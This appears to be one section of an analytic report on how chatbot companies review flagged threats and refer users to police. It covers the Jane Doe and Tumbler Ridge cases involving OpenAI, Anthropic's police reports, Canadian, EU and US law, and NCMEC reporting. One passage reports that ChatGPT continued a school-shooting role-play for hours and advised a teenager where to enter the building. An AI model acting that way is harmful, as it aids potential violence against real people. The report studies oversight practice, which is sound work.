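If every alert is either serious or not, two reviewers who disagree on 20 alerts have made at least 20 errors between them, because exactly one of them is wrong each time. They may have made more, since both could have dismissed the same true alert.

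The capture-recapture formula from the comparison of two detectors also gives a rough estimate of how many serious cases both reviewers missed. If every escalation was correct and the reviewers' errors were independent, the 1,000 alerts contained 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 serious cases. Each reviewer recognised half of them, and both missed 10. Reviewers with the same training probably share some blind spots, so the true number is likely to be higher.

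When two reviewers disagree, a third person can decide the label, as in Stamatis and colleagues' study of conversations with the chatbot Ash, but that label may still be wrong. Some disagreements are about policy. Two reviewers may both believe the warehouse worker means what he writes but disagree about whether a threat without a named victim meets the company's standard. More training in reading conversations won't resolve this, because they already understand the conversation in the same way. The company has to state the standard more clearly.

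### The Jane Doe lawsuit

In April 2026, a San Francisco woman sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that the company's monitor flagged her stalker and that a person then restored his access. No court had ruled on these claims when her lawyers filed the complaint.

According to the complaint, Doe's former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, came to believe after months of using ChatGPT that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. He also had ChatGPT write psychological reports that portrayed her as abusive, and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

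Around 28 August 2025, OpenAI told him that it was closing his account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and later that day OpenAI rejected the appeal, saying it had carefully reviewed the account and would consider no further appeals. The next day it restored the account and wrote that it had closed it by mistake. The complaint says a member of the safety team made this decision after reviewing the account.

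If this is correct, OpenAI reached opposite conclusions about the same account within about a day. The complaint doesn't contain enough evidence to show which conclusion was wrong. Doe doesn't have the man's chat logs, so her lawyers worked from the reports he sent her, his descriptions of his chats, and emails to OpenAI that he copied her on.

The employee may also never have seen the most alarming evidence, because it may be newer than the review. According to the complaint's introduction, the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" when the employee reviewed it. But the complaint's detailed narrative traces these titles to a screenshot that the man sent Doe on about 25 September, almost four weeks after the review.

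The flag could have been false. A list of files that the man sent to OpenAI included one about a claim of 400 million "in-utero asphyxiations" per night, which he blamed on mothers' breathing during sleep. A classifier might mistake such material for a plan to kill large numbers of people. A reviewer looking for a weapon could then have correctly found none and still missed that the man was harassing a particular woman. This is only one possible explanation, but it shows the risk of having a reviewer check only the category that the monitor flagged.

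OpenAI allegedly received more warnings after it restored the account. The man sent its trust and safety team a link to a report that named Doe. The team replied about his missing subscription and suggested that he check whether he had logged into the right account. He later wrote that he needed help in "a matter of life or death". In November, Doe reported him as her stalker and asked OpenAI to ban him. OpenAI replied from its support address that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more.

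In January 2026, police arrested the man, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial. Edelson PC argues that the arrest proves the original ban was right. The arrest makes the man look dangerous in retrospect, but a reviewer in August could not have known about it, and it doesn't show that he had used ChatGPT to plan an armed attack.

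OpenAI said it was first informed of the situation on 8 April 2026 and suspended the account that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she received in November. OpenAI also told the San Francisco Standard that it was reviewing her filing and had suspended the relevant accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*. OpenAI did not explain in either statement why it reversed the ban in August.

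On 13 April, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. The logs could show what the reviewer was able to read. Assessing the reviewer's decision would also require knowing which messages set off the flag and what instructions the reviewer had.

### What could make reviewers more reliable

A second reader helps most when the two work separately. If two people like Reviewer B read each alert independently and the company escalates whenever either considers it serious, they catch 91% of true alerts instead of 70%, but they also escalate 4% of false ones instead of 2%. If both must agree, they catch only 49%. Requiring two separate readers to approve lifting a ban would lower the chance of wrongly restoring a dangerous account from 30% to 9%, if their errors were independent.

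Having two reviewers work together may not reduce misses. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets. One was to have two people search together, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that this did not raise detection. A possible reason is that two people who both expect to find nothing could easily reassure each other.

The only one of the seven changes that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. People then found more targets during the normal periods, when targets were rare and they got no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms, as expected if the bursts made them more willing to report a target without making them better at recognizing one. Accepting more false alarms to catch more targets would be worthwhile for Reviewer B but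 not for Reviewer A.

Feedback on every case can make reviewers more reluctant to report rare problems. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity raised the criterion by about one standard deviation more in studies with feedback after each trial than in studies without it. They suggest that people become even more reluctant to report anything when they are repeatedly told they were right to report nothing. The comparison is mostly between different studies, so other differences in design may have contributed.

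Feedback that stresses misses makes people report more. In a simulated mammogram screening task that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people report too many. A company could show reviewers the true alerts they had dismissed, without exaggerating the number. But it would first have to find those cases, and someone who was wrongly cleared may never come to its attention again.

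Rewards might also help reviewers notice rare true alerts. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards, although a target's frequency still influenced them more than its reward. Many companies count how many cases a reviewer closes per day, which rewards quick dismissals because closing an alert takes less work than escalating it.

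Hiding the machine's score until the reviewer has made a judgment should reduce automation bias, and it would let the company compare two separate opinions. The clinicians who read the 600 random Ash conversations worked this way, but none of the experiments above tests the method on people who judge threats. If the queue is sorted from highest score to lowest, reviewers can guess an alert's score from its position, so the company would have to shuffle alerts within each batch.

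Reducing the number of alerts helps only if the company removes mostly false ones. If a better classifier cut the invented company's daily alerts to 148 without losing a true one, as in the earlier example, the share of true alerts would rise from 30% to 57%. If the company instead capped the queue at 148 and dropped the rest at random, reviewers would have as much time for each alert as they would with the better classifier, but the share of true alerts would stay at 30% and about 41 true alerts a day would never reach them.

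## The decision to ban an account or tell the police

Suppose a reviewer escalates the warehouse worker's case on Wednesday. The company can ban him, tell the police, do both or do nothing. It can reverse a mistaken ban by restoring the account, but it can't undo a visit by armed officers. Companies therefore want more evidence before telling the police than before banning a user. When the evidence is strong enough only for a ban, the user loses his account and the company doesn't tell the police.

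### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described gun violence over several days, according to Mint's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Lawsuits against OpenAI claim that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

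In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence dated 26 February 2026, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explains that reviewers had to decide whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account that month but did not refer it to the police because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

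About a dozen employees had discussed the case. Some took the messages as a sign of real violence and wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). Some lawsuits also claim that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved.

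Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it didn't catch her.

On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police earlier. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

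| Stage | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the account | Yes, in June 2025 | Not known |
| Staff review it | Yes | Only after the attack |
| Reviewers see a serious threat | Yes, according to the Journal and the lawsuits | Not before the attack |
| Company cuts off access | Yes | Not before the attack |
| Company tells the police | Not before the attack | Only after the attack |

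The first account was considered for referral to the police but not referred, so a more sensitive classifier or a shorter queue would have made no difference. The second account was either missed by the monitoring or flagged in an alert that nobody read. Better detection could have helped with the second, since a user who returns after a ban for violent content deserves more attention than a new user who writes the same things.

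O'Leary promised better detection of returning users, direct contacts with the Canadian police, and regular checks of the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use for violence. Those checks may catch other cases, but the automated systems had flagged the first account.

A referral in June 2025 would have given the police eight months to act, compared with three days in the warehouse worker's case. The referral might still have failed, depending on what the police found and did. In the opinion article *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, Bruno (2026) warns against assuming that one report would certainly have prevented the attack.

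### How OpenAI changed its test

OpenAI's test required a threat to be both credible and imminent. A threat is credible if the user seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if the attack seems close. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who knew in June 2025 when the attack would happen could have decided that the threat was not imminent. A strict imminence rule can therefore exclude the cases in which the police would have the most time to act.

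O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to attack without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. OpenAI has not published the detailed criteria, but an invented example shows how much such a change can matter. Suppose 60% of future attackers mention a target, 70% a weapon and 40% a time, each independently of the others. Among users who only fantasise or write fiction, suppose 30% mention a target, 50% a weapon and 10% a time.

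| Rule | Referred, out of 100 future attackers | Referred, out of 1,000 harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| All three elements required | 17 | 15 |
| Any two elements sufficient | 60 | 200 |

The looser rule catches more than three times as many attackers but refers 13 times as many harmless users. In reality, harmless users would outnumber attackers by far more than ten to one, so most of the extra referrals would be of harmless users.

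O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. The company already knew that the user had killed eight people, so this statement is weak evidence of how reviewers would handle a similar case without knowing the outcome. OpenAI could test the new criteria by taking old cases it declined to refer, removing names and dates, and giving them to reviewers who had never seen them.

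The new criteria may also predate the attack. O'Leary writes that the work with outside experts began "several months" before her letter, but she doesn't mention anyone using the revised criteria to re-examine accounts that OpenAI had already banned. A company that loosens its test for referring cases can apply the new test to those it decided not to refer in the previous year. If OpenAI had done so before February 2026, and if its statement about the account is right, it would have reported Van Rootselaar before the attack.

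### Why one attack can't show that a threshold was wrong

Everyone who judges the decision now knows how the case ended, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they did in June 2025. The reviewers also had other alarming cases to consider. According to Mint, one involved a teenager in Texas who used ChatGPT after school to role-play shooting his teachers and classmates. He uploaded pictures of himself with a gun, a map of his school and photos of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. ChatGPT continued the role-play for hours and advised him where to enter the building.

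OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him either, and employees knew of no violence by him since then. He had specified a target and a weapon. OpenAI's lawyers say none of the more than 10,000 messages on Van Rootselaar's account mentioned her school. A reviewer comparing the two cases might well have considered him more dangerous than her.

Suppose 1,000 escalated accounts look equally alarming and two of their owners later attack. When a reviewer read each account, the risk that its owner would attack was 0.2%. After an attack, the public learns about one of the two attackers and nothing about the 998 other people. The attack doesn't show whether a 0.2% risk justifies calling the police. That depends on how the harm of missing an attack compares with the harm of reporting people who would never have attacked.

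To judge its threshold for referral, a company needs to know what happened in the cases it decided not to refer. It could check those cases against court records and news reports a year or two later. If it followed up 10 cases and found no violence, the true risk could still be as high as 26%. After 3,000 cases without violence, the upper limit on the risk would be 0.1%. A company that decides against a few dozen referrals a year would need to pool its data with other companies to reach 3,000 cases.

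Cases that the company referred can't show what would have happened without a referral, because a visit from the police may change what the person does. The most useful comparison is between cases just above and just below the threshold for referral. These users should be similar except that the police heard about only one group, so a difference in later violence would suggest how much referrals help. But attacks are so rare that the comparison would need a large sample. It would also intrude on people's privacy, because the company would have to keep track of users it had decided not to report.

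### From 15 a year to 200 a quarter

According to the Journal's account, as relayed by Mint, OpenAI staff from investigations, operations, product policy and the legal team met in the summer of 2025 and reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria for referrals. OpenAI was making about 15 to 30 referrals a year at the time. The investigators wanted many more, while the legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly in line with Altman's views. One case involved a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting and whom OpenAI had reported.

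OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of over 800 a year, which is about 27 to 53 times the earlier number. The comparison is rough because the earlier number comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Journal and may not cover the same things. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can check the newer number independently.

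Suppose a company once made 5 referrals a quarter and now makes 200. The numbers below are invented.

| | Referrals | Real threats referred | Real threats not referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 4 | 96 |
| After better detection and judgment | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| After a lower bar with no better judgment | 200 | 12 | 88 |
| After a fortyfold rise in threats and harmless cases | 200 | 160 | 3,840 |

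The total is 200 each time, but the share of real threats that the company refers ranges from 4% to 80%, and the share of referrals that are correct ranges from 6% to 80%. If the company improves its detection and judgment, the share of correct referrals falls from 80% to 40%, even though the company reports 20 times as many real threats. Neither the number of referrals nor the share that are correct is enough on its own to judge how well the company identifies and refers real threats.

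A lower bar for referral plausibly explains part of the rise at OpenAI, since O'Leary said the company had loosened its criteria. Its staff also know that a decision not to refer a case can end in court, which gives them a reason to report doubtful cases. But we can't tell from the count how much of the rise this explains.

### Anthropic's two reports

Anthropic reported two users to the police within about six weeks in 2026, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Anthropic banned him and informed the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking. As of early September, police had not arrested him.

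The other user was a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida. Early one Saturday morning she told Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office, and the following night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitor flagged the messages, staff read them and the company told the police, who arrested her at home. She faces a felony charge for making a written threat. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) also reports that she told investigators she used Claude like a diary.

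Both users had named a target and a weapon, but neither account of the cases mentions a planned date. A company that required a target, means and timing before reporting a user might have reported neither. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has such a rule because, as Brinsa points out, it hasn't published a threshold, a deadline or a description of who decides.

The San Francisco report took more than three and a half days, though the weekend may explain some of the delay. At that speed, the police would not hear about the warehouse worker, whom the monitor flagged on a Tuesday night, until Saturday, after his attack. The San Francisco case is a poor guide to Anthropic's usual threshold for reporting, because the threat was against the company's own chief executive.

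### Arguments for more referrals, and for fewer

The police can check whether someone owns a gun, look for earlier complaints and talk to the family. A reviewer at a chatbot company has only the text and some account data. If she must be sure that a threat is credible before anyone calls the police, she has to decide with less information than they would have. On this view, the company should pass on serious threats and let the police judge them.

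British Columbia disputes that OpenAI's commitment to privacy prevented it from telling the police. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province argues that OpenAI had the attacker's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy already allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. The policy didn't require OpenAI to do so.

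There are also good reasons not to call the police. Mint reports that OpenAI is concerned about the distress an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family. If the Texas teenager was only fantasising, a visit could have led people at his school to see him as a potential killer. Armed officers who expect a gunman can also misread the situation and injure or kill someone.

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, raises a legal objection in The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. Police normally need a judge's permission to read private messages. If a company sends them users' conversations as a precaution, they can read messages no judge would have let them seize. He also expects users to avoid subjects such as terrorism, crime and mental illness.

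Privacy worries begin before a case reaches the police. In a proposed class action described in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users accuse OpenAI of misleading them about how private their chats are. They say outside contractors read millions of users' chats. Other people are suing OpenAI because they think it reports too little.

Reporting more users to the police could catch fewer attackers if it makes people stop confiding in chatbots. Suppose 80 of 100 future attackers write about their plans and the company reports a fifth of them, or 16. It then loosens its criteria and reports two-fifths. If news of the arrests leaves only 50 attackers who still write about their plans, the company reports 20. If only 30 still do, it reports 12, fewer than before. Harmless people who stop writing could also lose a way to talk about violent thoughts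 they don't intend to act on.

### Weighing an attack against a mistaken visit

Much of the dispute comes down to two costs. Let p be the chance that a user will attack if nobody steps in, and q the chance that a referral prevents the attack. L is the harm of an attack and C the harm of referring someone who would never have attacked. The expected benefit of a referral is p × q × L, and its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. They are equal at the break-even probability:

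p* = C / (C + q × L)

If the user's risk is above p*, a referral does more good than harm on average. The table expresses the harm of an attack as a number of mistaken police visits that would be equally bad.

| One attack is as bad as | Chance that a referral prevents it | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mistaken visits | 30% | 3.2%, or 1 in 31 |
| 10,000 mistaken visits | 30% | 0.033%, or about 1 in 3,000 |
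| 10,000 mistaken visits | 3% | 0.33%, or about 1 in 300 |

If referrals often work, someone who considers a school shooting 10,000 times as bad as a mistaken police visit should accept a threshold as low as a 1 in 3,000 risk of an attack. At that threshold, police would make about 10,000 mistaken visits for every attack they prevented. If referrals seldom work, the same person's threshold should be ten times as high. A company therefore needs to know what the police do with its reports to set its threshold sensibly.

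We can also use the formula to work out how a company's threshold weighs an attack against a mistaken police visit. Suppose a company refers users only if it thinks they have at least a 10% chance of attacking, and that referring someone who would otherwise attack prevents the attack 30% of the time. The company is then treating an attack as only 30 times as bad as a mistaken visit. Few people would defend that ratio for a mass shooting. The company might reply that it doubts the 30% figure, or that nobody can estimate a user's risk from a chat.

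That second reply is serious, because a reviewer can sort cases into more and less alarming but cannot tell a risk of 1 in 300 from a risk of 1 in 3,000 by reading a conversation. The choice in the table depends on that difference. Follow-up data on declined referrals would also help, by showing how often users in each category go on to attack.

C also grows with the number of referrals. The first hundred reports a year may take the police little time, but the hundred-thousandth takes officers away from better-founded ones. This is the strongest reason against reporting every disturbing conversation, which Bruno says would overwhelm the police. A large number of referrals also lowers q, since officers who have checked many unfounded reports may spend less time on the next one.

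The same formula applies to bans, with different numbers. A mistaken ban does much less harm than a mistaken police visit, so the company can ban a user when the risk is lower. But a ban leaves an armed user free to act, and it ends the conversation the company was watching. If he opens another account and nobody recognises him, the monitor starts again without his history.

A company faces different risks from society when it decides whether to report a user to the police. A mistaken report harms the user, who will seldom sue, and before 2026 the public rarely learned when a company chose not to report someone. Since Tumbler Ridge, a decision not to report can bring dozens of lawsuits. A company that minimises its own risks will now report more people than it used to, whether or not its earlier threshold was too high to serve the public interest.

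### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, no Canadian law in force requires chatbot companies to report threats of violence. Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, passed its second reading in the House of Commons on 29 October, according to Rebel News' *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech*. It then went to the heritage committee. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, told reporters after appearing before the committee that he was open to "reasonable" amendments, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*.

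The bill's chatbot duties wouldn't require companies to call the police either. In the text published by the Parliament of Canada, section 51 would make a chatbot interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Section 58 would make companies disclose their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police about such users. Companies would also have to tell a regulator how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances.

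These disclosures would fill some of the gaps in OpenAI's figure of more than 200. A regulator would learn how often a company notified the police, but would still need to ask how often it had considered doing so and decided against it, because the provisions on police notifications don't require that count.

Neilson fears that companies will over-report anyway, because the duties are vague and the penalties reach 3% of global revenue. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants Parliament to go further and has asked for changes to the Criminal Code that would hold AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor quoted in CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), thinks existing offences together with Bill C-34 would be enough.

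In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act already requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers likely future crimes as well as past ones, and suspicion is a lower bar than "credible and imminent". It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted information. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, so it accepts that the Act covers at least some of its services.

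In the United States, the federal Stored Communications Act lets companies hand over messages if they believe in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. It doesn't require them to look for such emergencies or report them. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but doesn't require them to tell the police about users who threaten others.

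American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house once they know about it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. A similar duty for threats wouldn't necessarily produce as many reports, because abuse images are easier to identify than a sincere threat and may be more common. But it would remove much of the discretion that OpenAI's leaders used in June 2025.

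### The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge

Courts may decide whether such a duty already exists. Families and survivors filed the first seven lawsuits in April 2026. Teachers, students and a principal sued in September. So did British Columbia and the local school district, which want OpenAI to help pay for a new school. By November there were 41 lawsuits before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in the federal court for Northern California.

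OpenAI asked her on 18 November to dismiss them all. One plaintiff, whose wife died in the attack, had invoked California psychotherapists' duty to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, and that ChatGPT is a service, so the rules on defective products don't apply.

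OpenAI's lawyers also pointed out that use of the attacker's account fell from an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. This supports the claim that there was little to see shortly before the attack. But the plaintiffs are challenging a decision made in June 2025, and a user who writes much less after months of violent messages may have lost interest or may have finished planning.

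The chats could settle some of these points. The full record runs to more than 4,000 pages and 29,000 messages, and OpenAI wanted it kept sealed, partly to protect the Canadian police investigation. On 3 December, Corley ordered most of the chat material in the case to be made public, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She allowed OpenAI to black out one person's name and instructions for making explosives or other weapons. The complaints had to be filed without their other redactions by 8 December. The two sides still had to agree on what to black out in the complete logs.

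OpenAI has also asked for the trial to take place in British Columbia, and Corley scheduled a hearing on that request for 17 December. The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI in September to hand over records of its policies and of Van Rootselaar's interactions with ChatGPT, and OpenAI has asked the provincial Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

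## What authorities do with the reports they receive

Suppose the monitor, the reviewer and the manager were all right about the warehouse worker, and the company reports him to the police on Wednesday afternoon. The police have until Friday's shift change to find him, but the report may not contain the information they need.

### What makes a report usable

The police first need to know who he is. His account may show only a nickname, an email address and the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) he wrote from. Officers usually have to ask the internet provider for the name behind an IP address. They also need a location. If he never named the warehouse and connected through a mobile network, the company may not know which of several police forces to call.

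A report has to make clear how urgent the case is. One that quotes the message about Friday should go straight to an officer, while one headed "violent content" may wait behind dozens of others. The officer also needs the messages themselves, in a form she can lawfully open. If she wants to see the messages from the other four evenings, somebody at the company has to answer her on Wednesday night. OpenAI takes requests from government agencies through an online portal. It counted 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, 146 requests for account content and 620 for other data, but these figures don't include response times.

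A report can fail if any one of these five things is missing. If each were present in 90% of correct reports, independently of the others, only 59% would have all five.

### From the company to NCMEC to the police

Reports of child sexual abuse in the United States are the best-documented example of this stage. Companies have a legal duty to report abuse material, child sex trafficking and attempts to lure children online. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that Congress established.

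NCMEC's staff and software compare the reported files with known ones, label new files by content and the children's apparent age, and try to work out where the offence took place. NCMEC then makes the report available to the police there, often an Internet Crimes Against Children task force if the offence was in the United States.

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all from companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. About 77% concerned users outside the United States, 9% concerned users inside it, and 14% were of unknown origin. NCMEC marked more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

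NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if the company supplied enough information for the police to work with, usually details of the user, the images and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if the company supplied too little, or if the image has gone viral and many people have reported it before. It counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. These add up to 2 million more than the total number of reports, which NCMEC doesn't explain, so the exact share of usable reports is unclear. In more than 10% of the companies' reports, over 2 million, NCMEC couldn't tell where the offence had happened. It can give such a report to federal agencies but can't refer it to a local force.

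The law contributes to this problem because it requires companies to report but lets them decide most of the details to include. A company can therefore comply fully and still send a report that detectives can't use.

OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, 69% more than the 75,027 it sent in the same period of 2025. The 2026 reports covered 126,226 pieces of content, about one each. These counts don't measure how many reports led to an investigation. NCMEC names 12 companies that made at least 100 reports in 2025 and left out the location in more than half of them. OpenAI isn't on the list, so at least half of its reports that year must have contained enough information to locate the offence. The list includes X.AI, Amazon AI Services and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI.

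Even when reports are complete, police may not be able to tell which to investigate first. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford interviewed 66 people, including police officers, NCMEC staff and employees of technology companies. The paper describes two reports that look the same, each about a person who uploaded one abusive image. Investigating one may lead nowhere, while investigating the other uncovers a man who is abusing a child at home.

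Stanford researchers describe several problems that make the reports harder to act on. Many companies leave fields in the reporting form blank, often because their safety staff can't get engineers to connect the form properly to their systems. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) has struggled to improve the software that could link several reports about one person. US officers may also need a warrant to open the reported file.

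Estimates the team collected suggest that between 5% and 8% of US reports lead to an arrest. The other reports weren't necessarily wrong. Police couldn't identify the people in some of them, and investigators had no time for others. The arrest rate therefore can't replace precision as a measure of the companies' detection.

### A million reports from Amazon

In 2025, Amazon scanned images and videos collected from the public web to train AI models. It removed the suspected abuse material and reported it to NCMEC. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called these reports "inactionable" in a Bloomberg interview, republished by NDTV Profit as *Amazon Found High Volume Of Child Sex Abuse Material In AI*. The reports contained almost nothing about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. Amazon replied that it didn't have this information because of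 how it had sourced the data.

Most of the reports also turned out to be wrong. Amazon later had people review the files from all 1,098,047 reports. The reviewers confirmed 4,376 (0.4%) as abuse material, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671.

Amazon had used hash-matching, which normally produces very few false matches. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. Exact hash-matching has no threshold, so the tool must have accepted files that merely resembled known ones. That was reasonable for cleaning training data, because deleting an innocent picture does almost no harm, but it was a poor way to decide what to send to a clearinghouse for the police.

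Amazon could have checked the files first. At 10 seconds each, reviewing 1.1 million files would take one person about 3,050 hours, or less than two years of work. Looking at suspected abuse images is distressing, which is a good reason to use software first, but Amazon's staff eventually had to look at them anyway.

The false reports also inflated the public figures. NCMEC counted more than 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before, but Amazon has since withdrawn about 73% of the 2025 reports. Without Amazon's reports, the number still rose about sixfold.

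Many of the remaining reports also contained little detail. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) sorts them by what the user or company had done.

| Reports linked to generative AI in 2025, without Amazon's | Number |
|---|---|
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without prompts | over 145,000 |
| Too little information to tell how AI was involved | over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from images and prompts | over 30,000 |
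| Abuse material found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | about 3,000 |

The reports in the second row make up about 40% of the table's total. A detective who receives one of these may not know whether the user made a new image, altered a photograph of a real child or only typed a request that the software refused.

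Pressure from Congress seems to have improved the reports. In April 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies that together sent 81% of the reports in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. NCMEC had complained to him that companies boast about how many reports they send but don't mention that "millions of reports lack basic information", as quoted by Capitol Releases. xAI (2026), the company behind the chatbot Grok, told Grassley that it sent over 135,000 reports in 2025 and learned from NCMEC late that year that they lacked useful details. NCMEC has since said that all eight companies significantly improved their reports and that more of the reports are now actionable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety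 Results*.

That improvement depended on an organisation that sees every company's reports and can tell each company what its reports are missing. No comparable clearinghouse exists for threats of violence. If OpenAI reports a threat to one police force and Anthropic reports one to another, neither force can compare the two companies' reports, and an officer who finds a report useless may never tell the company.

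### Files that no employee has opened

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, which usually means police need a warrant to look through private files. It doesn't restrict private companies. Under the private search doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), police can repeat a search that a private party has already made, as long as they don't go beyond it. In that case, employees of a delivery company had opened a damaged parcel and found white powder, so a federal agent could look inside it without a warrant.

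If a Google employee opens an image and reports it, a detective can open it too. If only software has examined the file, by comparing its fingerprint with a list, then nobody has seen the picture, and it is debatable whether there was an earlier search for the detective to repeat. Four federal appeals courts have split evenly on this.

| Court | Case | Could police open the matched file without a warrant? |
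|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit (Texas and two other states) | *United States v. Reddick* (2018) | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit (Ohio and three other states) | *United States v. Miller* (2020) | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit (California and eight other states) | *United States v. Wilson* (2021) | No |
| Second Circuit (New York and two other states) | *United States v. Maher* (2024) | No, but prosecutors could still use the evidence |

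In *Miller*, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that a fingerprint match made the files' contents virtually certain, so the detective who opened them learned nothing important that Google's software hadn't already established.

In *Wilson*, Google's software matched four email attachments to images its staff had seen before, but no employee opened Wilson's own attachments. An investigator opened them and used what he saw to apply for a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that he had gone beyond Google's search, because Google had reported only the images' general category and he learned exactly what each one showed. The court threw out the evidence and the conviction.

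In *Maher*, the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth that police needed a warrant. It let the prosecution keep its evidence because the officers had relied in good faith on the law at the time. Officers in New York can't count on that good-faith exception now that the court has ruled.

The argument in *Miller* works if a match is nearly always right. Amazon's experience didn't involve a search of anyone's account, but with a threshold as loose as Amazon's, an officer who opened 250 matched files would find abuse in about one. A court can't assess the argument without knowing how strict the company's matching threshold was.

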